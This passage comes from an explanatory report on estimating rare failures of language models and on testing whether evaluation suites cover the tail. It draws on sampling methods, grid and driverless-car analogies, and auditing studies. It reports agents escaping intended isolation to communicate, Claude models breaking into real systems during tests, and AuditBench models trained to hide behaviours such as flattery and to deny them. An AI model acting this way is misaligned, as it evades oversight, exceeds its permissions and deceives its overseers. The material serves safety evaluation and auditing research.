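*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* scores the unadjusted estimates on the same problem. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods frequently returned zero because their search found no input that produced the token. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. A method related to subset simulation, applied to the model's internal activity, was less biased and usually scored best when overestimates and underestimates counted about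 equally. The extrapolation method scored best when underestimates counted much more, as they would for a catastrophic failure.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* samples 10,000 full replies to each of 313 openly harmful requests from each of five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 replies to 74.0% of the requests. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

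The study then samples from an altered, less safe version of each model and weights the harmful replies to estimate how often the original model would produce them. This matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 replies were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the comparison leaves out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 replies, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures. One estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to check with 10,000 replies. An ordinary rewording of the same request raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000, so even an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

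*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) reports a larger reduction in sampling, on a small model, Qwen 3 4B. The method blends the model with a version that no longer tends to refuse, measures how often various blends comply with a harmful request, and extends the trend to the original model. Pernice and Aranguri tested it on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to tell which of these the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts and which it would never answer. The method did this as well as direct sampling, with up to 30 times fewer replies.

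The 30-fold figure therefore applies to sorting prompts into two groups and does not mean that the estimated probabilities are as accurate as those from direct sampling. Like the forecasts from near-failures, the method also depends on a straight line continuing beyond the data. It outperformed a version of importance sampling that sampled only from the fully altered model, without the tuning that produced the 10- to 20-fold saving.

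Yang and colleagues tested rarer events, choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of a particular token. They train an altered model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 128 replies typically gave an estimate within a factor of 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeats. That is crude, but useful to someone who doesn't know whether a failure is one in a million or one in a billion. These results don't show that the method would work as well for a complicated failure in a large model.

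Gains can also be small. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the copying method from physics to half-written replies. The method pauses every few tokens, groups similar replies, and moves effort towards groups that seem likely to become harmful. If one partial reply with a weight of 0.001 is split into ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.0001.

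In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of the method was right on average over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability, and the gain over direct sampling was only about twofold. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B complied with a harmful request about once in 400 attempts. One rival method gave an estimate of zero in every run, and the importance sampling method with the 10- to 20-fold saving relied on the equivalent of a single failure. Liu and colleagues' estimate was closer, but it relied on the equivalent of 1.6 failures.

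### RareTrap and its artificial prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to ten open-weight models and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They use their method, RareTrap, to look for two failures that waste computing power rather than endanger anyone: a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, and a reply that almost entirely repeats itself. They tested for the second only on the open-weight models.

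Subset simulation moves from one case to the next in small steps, and text has no obvious equivalent. RareTrap therefore makes small changes to a list of 200 random numbers. A fixed rule turns each list into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, usually small, language model. The resulting prompts are strings of tokens, not requests written by a person. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

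Each run starts with up to 1,000 prompts and adds 900 at every level. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were replies of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the prompts at the last level led to replies of 20,000 tokens or more, which gives

$$0.1^3 \times 0.335 = 3.35 \times 10^{-4}$$

or about 1 in 3,000, after 3,700 tests. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 tests. In nearly all of its failures, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the user would have received no visible answer.

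Direct sampling would have worked in some of these cases. The same 1,900 tests would have produced about 25 failures in GPT-5.4, enough for a rough estimate, while 3,700 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have produced only about one. In 16 of the 40 evaluations of open-weight models, the failure was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough, and Phi-4-reasoning failed on every one. RareTrap's headline claim of needing as few as 200 tests applies only when failures are this common. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four set-ups and found that the averages agreed, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer failures.

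The estimates also depend heavily on the vocabulary used to build the artificial prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 wrote overlong replies 54.5% of the time when the prompts were built from its own vocabulary, but only 0.93% of the time when they were built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues call their probabilities "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence". A developer could use them to compare two models on the same prompts, but not to predict how many users will receive an overlong reply.

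### Rare prompts or rare replies?

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can mean that one prompt in 1,000 always causes the failure, or that every prompt causes it once in 1,000 replies. A tester who picks one prompt at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure in the first case and a 63% chance in the second. A developer might prevent the first kind of failure by blocking one kind of prompt, but the second requires checks on every reply.

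In deployment both kinds of chance operate together. If *e*(*x*) is the elicitation probability of prompt *x*, the overall failure rate is

$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,e(x)$$

Most of the studies estimate only one part of this sum.

| Study | What varies | What counts as a failure | Access to the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts | One token becomes the top prediction | Internal calculations |
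| *Estimating Tail Risks* | Replies | A judge model rates the reply harmful | Internal calculations |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Replies | The model complies with a harmful request | Token probabilities, plus a less safe version |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies | Chosen tokens appear or a score passes a threshold | Model weights |
| Liu and colleagues | Replies | A toxicity or harm score passes a threshold | Internal calculations |
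| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | The reply is very long or repetitive | Prompts and replies only |

RareTrap's tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are an exception. The open-weight models gave the same reply to a prompt every time, but these two models' replies were partly random, so their failure probabilities reflect the rarity of both the prompt and the reply.

Importance sampling is easier over replies than over prompts. A language model calculates the probability of each token it writes, so a tester with access to those numbers knows *p* exactly for any reply, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will type a given sentence. Wu and Hilton, and Eshra and colleagues, avoid the problem by inventing a prompt distribution with known probabilities, so their results do not carry over to real use. A developer with traffic logs could instead estimate how common broad kinds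 of conversation are, as in the crisis example, and weight the results accordingly.

### A search that misses a whole kind of failure

The most serious danger is that a search finds one kind of failure, misses another, and produces a low estimate of the failure rate with a small margin of error. Suppose an assistant can fail by insulting a user or by calmly agreeing with a delusion, and the risk score measures hostile language. Subset simulation discards the calm replies at the first threshold because they score no higher than harmless ones. It might then estimate that the assistant fails in 1 in 100,000 conversations, which is the correct rate for insults, even if it confirms delusions in 1 in 1,000.

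Structural engineers have the same difficulty. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that a structure can fail in several separate ways, and that a search has trouble reaching them all when regions of low probability lie between them. Small steps from one dangerous region rarely cross such a gap. Repeating the search from different starting points may help, but agreement between the runs is weak evidence if they all use the same misleading score.

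Liu and colleagues' experiments show how large the error can be. They set up several methods to estimate how often a story passes a high toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. This raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Two methods that had concentrated on the original failures now gave estimates about 60% too low, although both had been within 8% before. The copying method was usually within a few per cent, because it had kept sampling from the original model and had put some effort into less promising replies. A developer whose definition of harm is too narrow, or changes later, would face the same problem.

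Yang and colleagues conclude that choosing what guides the search involves a tradeoff between wasted tests and missed risk. Suppose the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. Searching for any deletion command would waste tests on many harmless attempts but cover the whole failure. Searching for one particular way of gaining permissions would waste fewer tests but could leave out most of the risk.

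Some failures can't be found by searching for them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore still see promise in methods that study a model's internal workings, even though importance sampling beat those methods in their tests.

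### Access and safety

Most of these methods require access that an outside auditor usually lacks. As the table shows, only RareTrap works with prompts and replies alone. Outsiders could use it on a commercial model, but they would have to pay for thousands of replies. Eshra and colleagues limited their runs on the commercial models to four levels because of the cost. Developers have full access to their models and can use any of the methods, so an auditor would need the same access or have to trust the developer's choice of altered model and risk score.

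Sampling severe failures on purpose can also be dangerous. To estimate how often a model gives usable instructions for a weapon, a tester may have to build a version that gives them readily and collect its replies. That version and the saved replies need at least as much protection as the original model. Eshra and colleagues suggest fixing the model by training it with the prompts and replies that RareTrap collects. Collecting these is fairly harmless for runaway replies, but for more dangerous behaviour the collection would be a list of working attacks. With agents, the tester deliberately makes destructive actions more likely, so the test has to run in a mock environment with no connection to real systems.

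## What if the dangerous condition is new, or strikes many systems at once?

Importance sampling and subset simulation can make a rare case common in a test, but only if the distribution the tester draws from contains it. Deployment simulation has the same gap because it replays past conversations. If a developer lets an assistant make payments from users' bank accounts for the first time, no past conversation shows what it does when a payment stalls and the bank's reply is unclear. Similarly, if a new model can work alone for a day and its predecessor managed an hour, the developer has no record of what happens in the twentieth hour.

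Past use is also a poor guide to conditions that hit many systems at once. Each system may look reliable in its own record, and people notice the danger only when they ask what would make all of them fail on the same day.

### A thousand failures, spread out or all at once

If 1,000 copies of a system each fail on one day in 1,000, the failures might be independent, or a shared cause might make all the copies fail on the same day.

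| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the daily number | 1 | 32 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Ten or more failures in one day | Once in about 25,000 years | Once in 1,000 days |
| Chance of no failure in 100 days | Practically zero | 90% |

If every failure does the same harm, the average harm is the same in both columns. Whether failures are independent or shared still matters when repair capacity is limited. A crew that can fix ten systems a day would almost never fall behind on independent failures, but a shared failure would leave 990 systems broken that day.

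The shared cause is also much harder to find by testing. If a tester watches all 1,000 systems for 100 days and sees no failures, the 100,000 results count as only 100 independent trials. They rule out daily failure rates above about 1 in 33, whereas 100,000 independent trials would rule out rates above about 1 in 33,000.

A mixture of the two is even more misleading. Suppose nine-tenths of each system's failures are independent, and the rest come from a cause that stops all 1,000 systems once in 10,000 days on average, or about every 27 years. There is a 90% chance that a log of the first three years would show nearly 1,000 separate failures but no mass failure, and so no trace of the shared cause. Yet this cause makes a day with ten or more failures over 900 times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent.

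Copies of an AI model share the same weights and often the same instructions and tools, so a condition that makes one copy fail will probably make many fail. Developers also cannot assume that test runs are independent just because they were designed to be. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another discovered a way to communicate.

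### The cold that raised demand and cut supply

A shared cause can also strike different parts of one system that depend on one another. This happened to the Texas power grid in February 2021, when Arctic air brought temperatures of −14°C to Austin and −12°C to Houston. The main account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid (NERC).

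On the evening of 14 February, electricity demand on the grid run by the Texas operator ERCOT reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. Overnight, power stations began to fail in large numbers. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was unavailable, nearly half the record demand.

The cold reduced the supply of power in several ways at once. Frozen equipment caused 44% of the failures and cuts in output at generating units across Texas and the neighbouring states. Fuel problems, mostly shortages of natural gas, caused another 31%. Gas wells had frozen, lost power or shut down to avoid freezing, and production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell to less than half its January average while homes needed more gas for heating. To save the grid, the operators cut off customers in turn, but this also cut power to some gas facilities that supplied power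 stations, which made the shortage worse.

At one point, ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to prevent the loss of another 17,000 megawatts and a possible blackout of the whole grid. They succeeded, but more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days, and at least 210 people died.

A planner could underestimate this danger by treating demand and gas failures as independent. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that demand reaches a critical level on one winter day in 1,000, and half the gas supply fails on one winter day in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide on one winter day in a million, or about once in 11,000 years. If the same cold spells cause both, they coincide on one winter day in 1,000, or about once in 11 years. The real grid's history looks more like the second case, since the 2021 freeze was the fourth cold-weather event in ten years to threaten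 grid reliability in this part of the country or beyond.

The temperature limits given for individual power stations were also misleading. Of the outages that freezing caused, 81% happened at temperatures above the minimum the unit was supposedly designed for. A planner who had modelled the cold spell correctly but trusted those limits would still have counted on many plants that failed.

ERCOT's links to other grids could carry only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts. The grid operators north and east of Texas brought in nearly 13,000 megawatts at the peak, from regions farther east that the cold had not reached. A developer who plans to switch to a backup model when the main one fails should likewise check whether the same condition would disable both.

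### A planning standard that takes effect slowly

In June 2023, FERC ordered a new standard for planning the grid against extreme heat and cold, and it approved the result in February 2025. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* requires planners in each region to do the following at least once every five years:

1. Choose one heat event and one cold event from at least 40 years of temperature data. Each must be among the 20 most extreme for the region, measured over three days.
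2. Model the future grid during each event, with demand, generation, power lines and transfers all adjusted for the temperature.
3. Build a variant of each case by changing the assumptions about generation, demand or transfers.
4. Simulate faults, such as the loss of a generator or of two circuits on the same towers, and check whether failures would spread.
5. Write a plan to correct the problem if the grid falls short in a main case, either with all its equipment working or after losing one component.

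Because planners apply one event to a whole region, the standard directly addresses the danger that many plants will fail together. But a planner could still meet it with a mild test. Planners may choose the mildest of the 20 events, which is equalled or exceeded about once every two years if the events are separate episodes in about 40 years of data. The variants need to change only one kind of assumption, although demand, generation and fuel supply all went wrong together in Texas. The result therefore depends heavily on how many plants a planner assumes will freeze.

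NERC's library of events is based on 43 years of past weather. In its approval letter, FERC (2025) expects NERC to add projections of future weather and acknowledges that planning alone will not remove the risk.

Most of the standard is not yet in force. Kang (2025) gives the timetable in *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, a presentation for ERCOT. The requirement to divide up responsibilities applies from 1 April 2026, the rules for choosing events and building cases from April 2028, and the rules for simulations and corrective plans from April 2030. ERCOT intends to finish its first study by December 2029, almost nine years after the freeze.

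### A low crash rate and a shared mistake

Waymo's driverless cars have a very good average record. By Waymo's count, they drove 271.3 million miles through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less common. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurance-funded research group IIHS, reports a similar result over about 50 million driverless miles.

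The human figures in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, where its cars had problems in 2026. In May the company stopped freeway rides in four metropolitan areas to improve how its cars handle construction zones (SFist, 2026). A day earlier it had suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reports a recall of more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 had entered freeway work zones.

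Even after the corrections, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo, which says no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

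The low crash rate is compatible with the freeway ban because an average over hundreds of millions of miles consists mostly of ordinary driving, and a comparison with human drivers on surface streets does not measure safety on freeways. The count of injury crashes also leaves out a car that enters a work zone and hits nobody, however dangerous the mistake was. A human driver who misreads a row of cones makes that mistake in one car, but every car running the same version of Waymo's software may make it, which is why the recall covered thousands of cars after 13 incidents.

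### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Waymo's cars can also fail together when each one does what its designers intended. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stayed stopped at traffic lights that had lost power, while others halted in the middle of junctions and forced drivers to swerve around them.

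According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

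An invented example shows why smaller outages gave so little warning. Suppose the people who answer the requests can handle ten a minute and normally receive two. An outage that raises this to eight a minute causes little delay. An outage that raises it to 20 adds ten requests a minute to the queue, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take 20 minutes to reach the front. Requests arrive only two and a half times as fast as in the smaller outage, but the wait has grown from seconds to 20 minutes.

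Testing one car at a dark traffic light, even thousands of times, would not have revealed this problem, because the failure was in the answering service that all the cars shared. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about outages so that they can cross more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also makes the fleet rely more on the software's judgment, which all the cars also share.

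### Building a scenario from causes

A developer can look for such failures by listing what the systems share, asking what could disrupt it, and following the effects one step at a time. Suppose a company runs 5,000 copies of an AI agent. They all use one search service, and they all ask the same small team to approve risky actions. The developer might reason as follows:

1. The search service breaks and returns empty results without an error message.
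2. Many agents conclude that the information does not exist and try a riskier way to finish their tasks.
3. They ask for approval, and the team receives thousands of requests within minutes instead of 50 an hour.
4. The reviewers start approving requests without reading them, or requests expire and some agents go ahead anyway.

The developer can test this sequence even if it appears in no log. They can test each step separately, for example by giving one agent empty results or by flooding the approval queue in a mock environment. A final test can run many agents together.

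Climate scientists do something similar with storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how an extreme event could unfold. In 2026, Tim Whittaker and Alejandro Di Luca built one for the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave. According to Hakim and Agrawal, Whittaker and Di Luca searched for a starting state of the atmosphere that would make the heat wave worse, and found one that made it 3.7°C hotter than in the hottest of 75 ordinary simulations.

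Hakim and Agrawal used almost the same technique to turn Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy. They began with the real atmosphere of 22 September 2022 and ran a weather model forward for two days. They then scored the result with a formula that, slightly simplified, is

$$J = (h - g)^2 + \alpha\,\overline{(\Delta T)^2} + \beta\,\overline{(\Delta h_1)^2}$$

Here *h* measures the forecast air pressure near where Sandy came ashore, and *g* is a very low target value. Δ*T* is the change to the starting temperatures, and the bar means an average over the whole model. The last term penalises abrupt changes in the pressure pattern during the first hour, to keep meaningless noise from building up in the starting state.

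The model can calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect *J*. The search adjusts the values slightly to lower *J*, runs the forecast again, and repeats this 1,000 times. In the unaltered forecast, Fiona ended near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa, while in the altered one it reached the US mid-Atlantic coast at 919 hPa.

The search also helped to identify the cause. The hurricane moved north much as before when Hakim and Agrawal kept only the changes to the storm, but it turned towards the coast and reached 954 hPa when they kept only the changes to its surroundings. Most of the effect came from a trough, a long area of low pressure high in the atmosphere, which moved slightly west and merged with the hurricane. Forecasters could watch for that combination. However, the model's grid was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, which may exaggerate the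 importance of the surroundings.

### What is a scenario worth without a probability?

The altered Fiona is a rare outcome. Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 more forecasts with random changes of about the same average size as those the search found, and none produced a storm close to the altered Fiona. By the rule of three, fewer than about 1 in 330 such random changes would produce a similar storm. The chance of such a storm in nature also depends on how often hurricanes and troughs like these occur.

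They suggest that one could estimate the chance of such a storm from the chances of its parts. To use invented numbers, if a suitable hurricane passes the coast once in five years, and one in 100 of these meets a strong enough trough in the right place, the storm happens about once in 500 years. The one-in-100 figure has to be the frequency of such troughs when a hurricane is present. Using their overall frequency would repeat the mistake of treating demand and gas supply in Texas as independent.

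Many decisions need only a rough probability. If a repair costs $1 million and would prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, it pays for itself if the disaster has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening during the system's life. An engineer may be confident that the chance is higher than that without knowing whether it is 1% or 10%. But engineers cannot calculate an overall failure rate from scenarios without probabilities, and such scenarios are a weak basis for choosing between two expensive repairs.

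A constructed scenario may also be impossible. The penalty α is meant to prevent this by keeping the starting state close to the real one, but the user chooses its size, and the result depends on that choice.

| Penalty, relative to the main experiment | Central pressure of the altered Fiona |
|---|---|
| None | 896 hPa |
| 1 | 919 hPa |
| 5 | about 940 hPa, similar to Sandy |
| 10 | 950 hPa |
| So large that it allows no changes | 976 hPa |

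Hakim and Agrawal therefore compared the altered atmosphere with measurements from weather balloons. As the storm began to strengthen rapidly, the coldest air in the trough was −22°C at a height of about 5.5 km. The record for that date and hour was −21°C at one nearby station and −20°C at another, where balloons had measured −23°C two days earlier in the season. The trough is therefore near the limit of what has been observed, so the scenario is extreme but believable. Finer versions of the same model also produced a storm deeper than Sandy, at 927 and 929 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal have not yet tried a detailed traditional model, which would be a stronger check.

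A developer can check each link in an AI scenario the same way. If agents that receive empty search results never try anything riskier in 1,000 trials, the scenario of the flooded approval team becomes much less plausible. If 30% of them do, the developer no longer needs to debate whether the scenario is far-fetched and can measure how many requests the team can handle.

The hardest objection to answer is that scenarios depend on what their writers imagine. Hakim and Agrawal chose the place, the target pressure, the penalty and the five hurricanes, and modelled the outcome on a disaster that had already happened. Their search found a route to that outcome that they had not specified, but it could not have identified a different kind of storm as a danger. Starting from a list of shared parts, as in the example of the 5,000 agents, relies less on imagining whole disasters, but someone can still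 leave a part off the list.

In Texas, however, the danger was already known. After a freeze in 2011 forced blackouts there, FERC and NERC recommended that power stations prepare for winter, and they later repeated the advice. When the cold returned in 2021, 26 of ERCOT's generating units still had no winter plan.

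## What evidence would show that a test suite covers the tail?

A developer can replay old conversations, search for rare failures and build scenarios from shared causes, and still not know what the finished suite leaves out. Evidence that the suite covers the tail has to come from the rare cases themselves. Matching the suite's mix of topics to real traffic would not reveal the gaps, just as a typical year can match the weather record and lack a heat wave. Deleting the ten crisis conversations from a suite of 10,000 would change no topic's share by more than 0.1 percentage points, while chance alone moves the share of a topic that makes up a tenth of traffic by about 0.3 points.

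### Agreement at the extremes

Engineers compare extremes with a return-level plot, which has the return period on the horizontal axis, usually on a logarithmic scale, and the value reached on the vertical axis. With 35 years of data, the highest yearly maximum goes at a return period of about 36 years, the second-highest at 18 and the third-highest at 12. The engineer then plots the simulated data on the same axes and checks whether the two sets still agree at the right-hand end, where the rarest events are.

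The plot also needs uncertainty bands. To draw them, the engineer resamples the data thousands of times, recalculates the curve each time, and shades the range that holds 95% of the curves. With a short record the bands are very wide. *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues, 2017) used climate simulations to study the wettest winter month in south-east England. With only 35 simulated years at a time, the upper edge of the band for the 1-in-100 rainfall was 234 mm. With all the simulations, the 1-in-100 rainfall was 205 to 210 mm. Only two simulated months exceeded 234 mm, a chance of about 1 in 2,000 per winter.

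A model could therefore exaggerate heavy rain a lot and still agree with a 35-year record. Overlapping bands are good evidence only if they are narrow. They also cover only the error from limited data, not the error from choosing the wrong curve. That second error is why some fits ruled out the 2021 heat in the Pacific Northwest.

A developer with a continuous risk score could draw the same plot for a suite and for real traffic. If one real conversation in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 12% or more, and the riskiest case in the suite has 1%, the suite is too mild. An adversarial suite should score well above real traffic overall, so the developer would check whether it reaches the worst scores seen in use.

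### Trusting extremes that nobody has observed

Climate scientists also have to judge simulated events more extreme than any on record. Their method, UNSEEN ("unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles"), uses old long-range forecasts. A weather service runs each forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. After a few weeks the runs have little in common, and each shows weather that could have happened but did not. Pooling them gives thousands of seasons instead of a few dozen.

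Kelder, Marjoribanks and colleagues, in *An open workflow to gain insights about low-likelihood high-impact weather events*, set out three tests that the pool should pass before anyone relies on its extremes:

1. **Independence.** Remove any trend, then calculate how closely each pair of runs rises and falls together from year to year. With 25 runs there are 300 pairs. Compare these correlations with those that unrelated runs would show by chance.
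2. **Stability.** Compare the distribution of simulated weather two months into the forecasts with the distributions at three, four, five and six months. A difference means that the model is drifting towards a climate of its own.
3. **Fidelity.** Draw 10,000 series from the pool, each as long as the real record. Calculate the mean, standard deviation, skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) of each. The real record's four values should fall within the middle 95% of the simulated ones.

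Even a correlation of 0.001 between every pair of 1,000 simulated years would reduce their effective sample size to about 500.

Thompson and colleagues applied the method to the floods of January 2014, when south-east England had 30% more rain than in any January for over a century. They pooled 22,400 simulated winter months, compared with 210 observed months for the same period. The simulations passed the fidelity test on all four measures. In the simulations, the chance of at least one month breaking the region's rainfall record was 7% in any given winter, which makes a new record slightly more likely than not within ten years. For four regions of England together, the chance was 34% a winter.

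A longer rainfall record, going back to 1880, gave a similar estimate for the south-east (6% instead of 7%), which supports the original figure. Some of the wettest simulated months came from pressure patterns that do not usually bring wet, stormy weather to Britain, so the simulations included new causes of flooding as well as more extreme versions of known ones. The British government used the method in its National Flood Resilience Review, according to the Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall*.

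But passing the fidelity test is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model whose year-to-year spread is 10% too small would still pass on standard deviation against 35 observations more than four times in five, because the spread of so small a sample often differs from the true spread by more than 10%. If the weather follows a bell curve, that model produces 1-in-1,000 events less than a third as often as it should. Three of the test's four measures also depend heavily on ordinary years. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) adds separate checks of the extremes for its AI weather model.

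All three cases that Kelder and colleagues studied had some problem. Simulated August temperatures in California drifted colder at the longest lead time. The standard deviation of British February rain failed the fidelity test. In Siberia, the spring of 2020 was hotter than all 75 raw simulations of it, which could mean that the heat was extremely rare or that the model could not produce it. The fidelity test showed that the model ran too cool, and the study finally concluded that one simulation did predict the heat wave. Whether the simulations included the heat wave therefore depended on how the researchers handled that bias.

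Researchers can run a stricter check when they know the whole distribution. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) trains a generator on 36 years of a long climate simulation and compares the generator's extremes with those in 660 years excluded from training. This shows whether the generator can extrapolate, though only within a simulated climate.

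A developer who uses language models to simulate users could apply all three tests. If the simulated users share the same few life stories, 100,000 conversations may be only as informative as a few hundred varied ones. If the users become more polite or vaguer as a conversation goes on, their later messages are unreliable. Their most alarming messages should also resemble the most alarming ones in real logs.

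### Hiding past incidents from the suite's builders

Past failures allow a more direct test of a suite. Someone hides a set of known failures, such as all those after a certain date, from the people building the suite. Once the builders have written their tests, they run the suite on the model versions that failed. The score is the share of hidden failures that the suite triggers and the grader flags.

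Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. The second search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, which led back to all four incidents and to no others as severe.

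Finding four out of four incidents is encouraging, but a search that finds only half of all incidents would still do so about 6% of the time. The four were also very similar, since they all happened in tests built by the same outside company, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the second search. The result is good evidence that the second search can find break-ins of this kind, but weak evidence about anything else. The first search missed an incident because the transcript was not among those it read, so a better grader would not have helped.

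Before scoring such a test, the developer has to decide what counts as recovering an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in earlier system cards. Anthropic's tests had found the problem in advance if observing the tendency is enough, but not if the suite has to produce an actual break-in. Someone can match almost any incident to some earlier test in hindsight, so the developer should set the rule before revealing the incidents.

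Even a well-run test of this kind is imprecise. If a suite finds 16 of 20 hidden incidents, the 95% interval for its recovery rate runs from 56% to 94%. The estimate is probably also too high, because people can only hide incidents that somebody noticed, and a suite is most likely to miss the failures that are hardest to notice. If a language model helps write the tests, its training data may include reports of the incidents, which could inflate the estimate further.

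### Planting failures for auditors to find

Researchers can make up for the shortage of incidents by planting flaws in a model. One team trains the flaw in, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The models were also trained not to admit to the behaviour.

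An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another model to write varied passages for the audited model to continue.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that had run its 106 standard scenarios on each model. The agent's success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. Most of Petri's scenarios offer opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. With the transcripts, the agent identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries asked the models about a third as many questions of their own, and often pursued ideas taken from Petri.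 A standard suite can therefore draw attention away from failures it doesn't cover.

Agents also did not always recognise a failure when a test brought it out. Petri's summaries for one model described its enthusiasm growing as conversations went on, which was the planted behaviour, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

How much a clean audit should reassure us depends on the audit's detection rate. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% belief that a model has a hidden flaw. If the audit method catches 58% of flaws, a clean result should lower that belief to 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, it should lower it only to 8%. Nobody knows which group a new commercial model would resemble. These detection rates also don't account for false alarms, because an agent with ten guesses can be right once and wrong nine times.

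What auditors find also depends on their access to the model and its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises a 2025 exercise in which four human teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Three teams found it, and the one that failed had no access to the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 exercise, in which auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

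Someone also has to confirm that the planted flaw is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an unmodified Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in the other six may not have missed anything. Sheshadri and colleagues' own checks were more reassuring, since all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model. But they warn that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than flaws that develop by themselves.

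### How much is still unseen?

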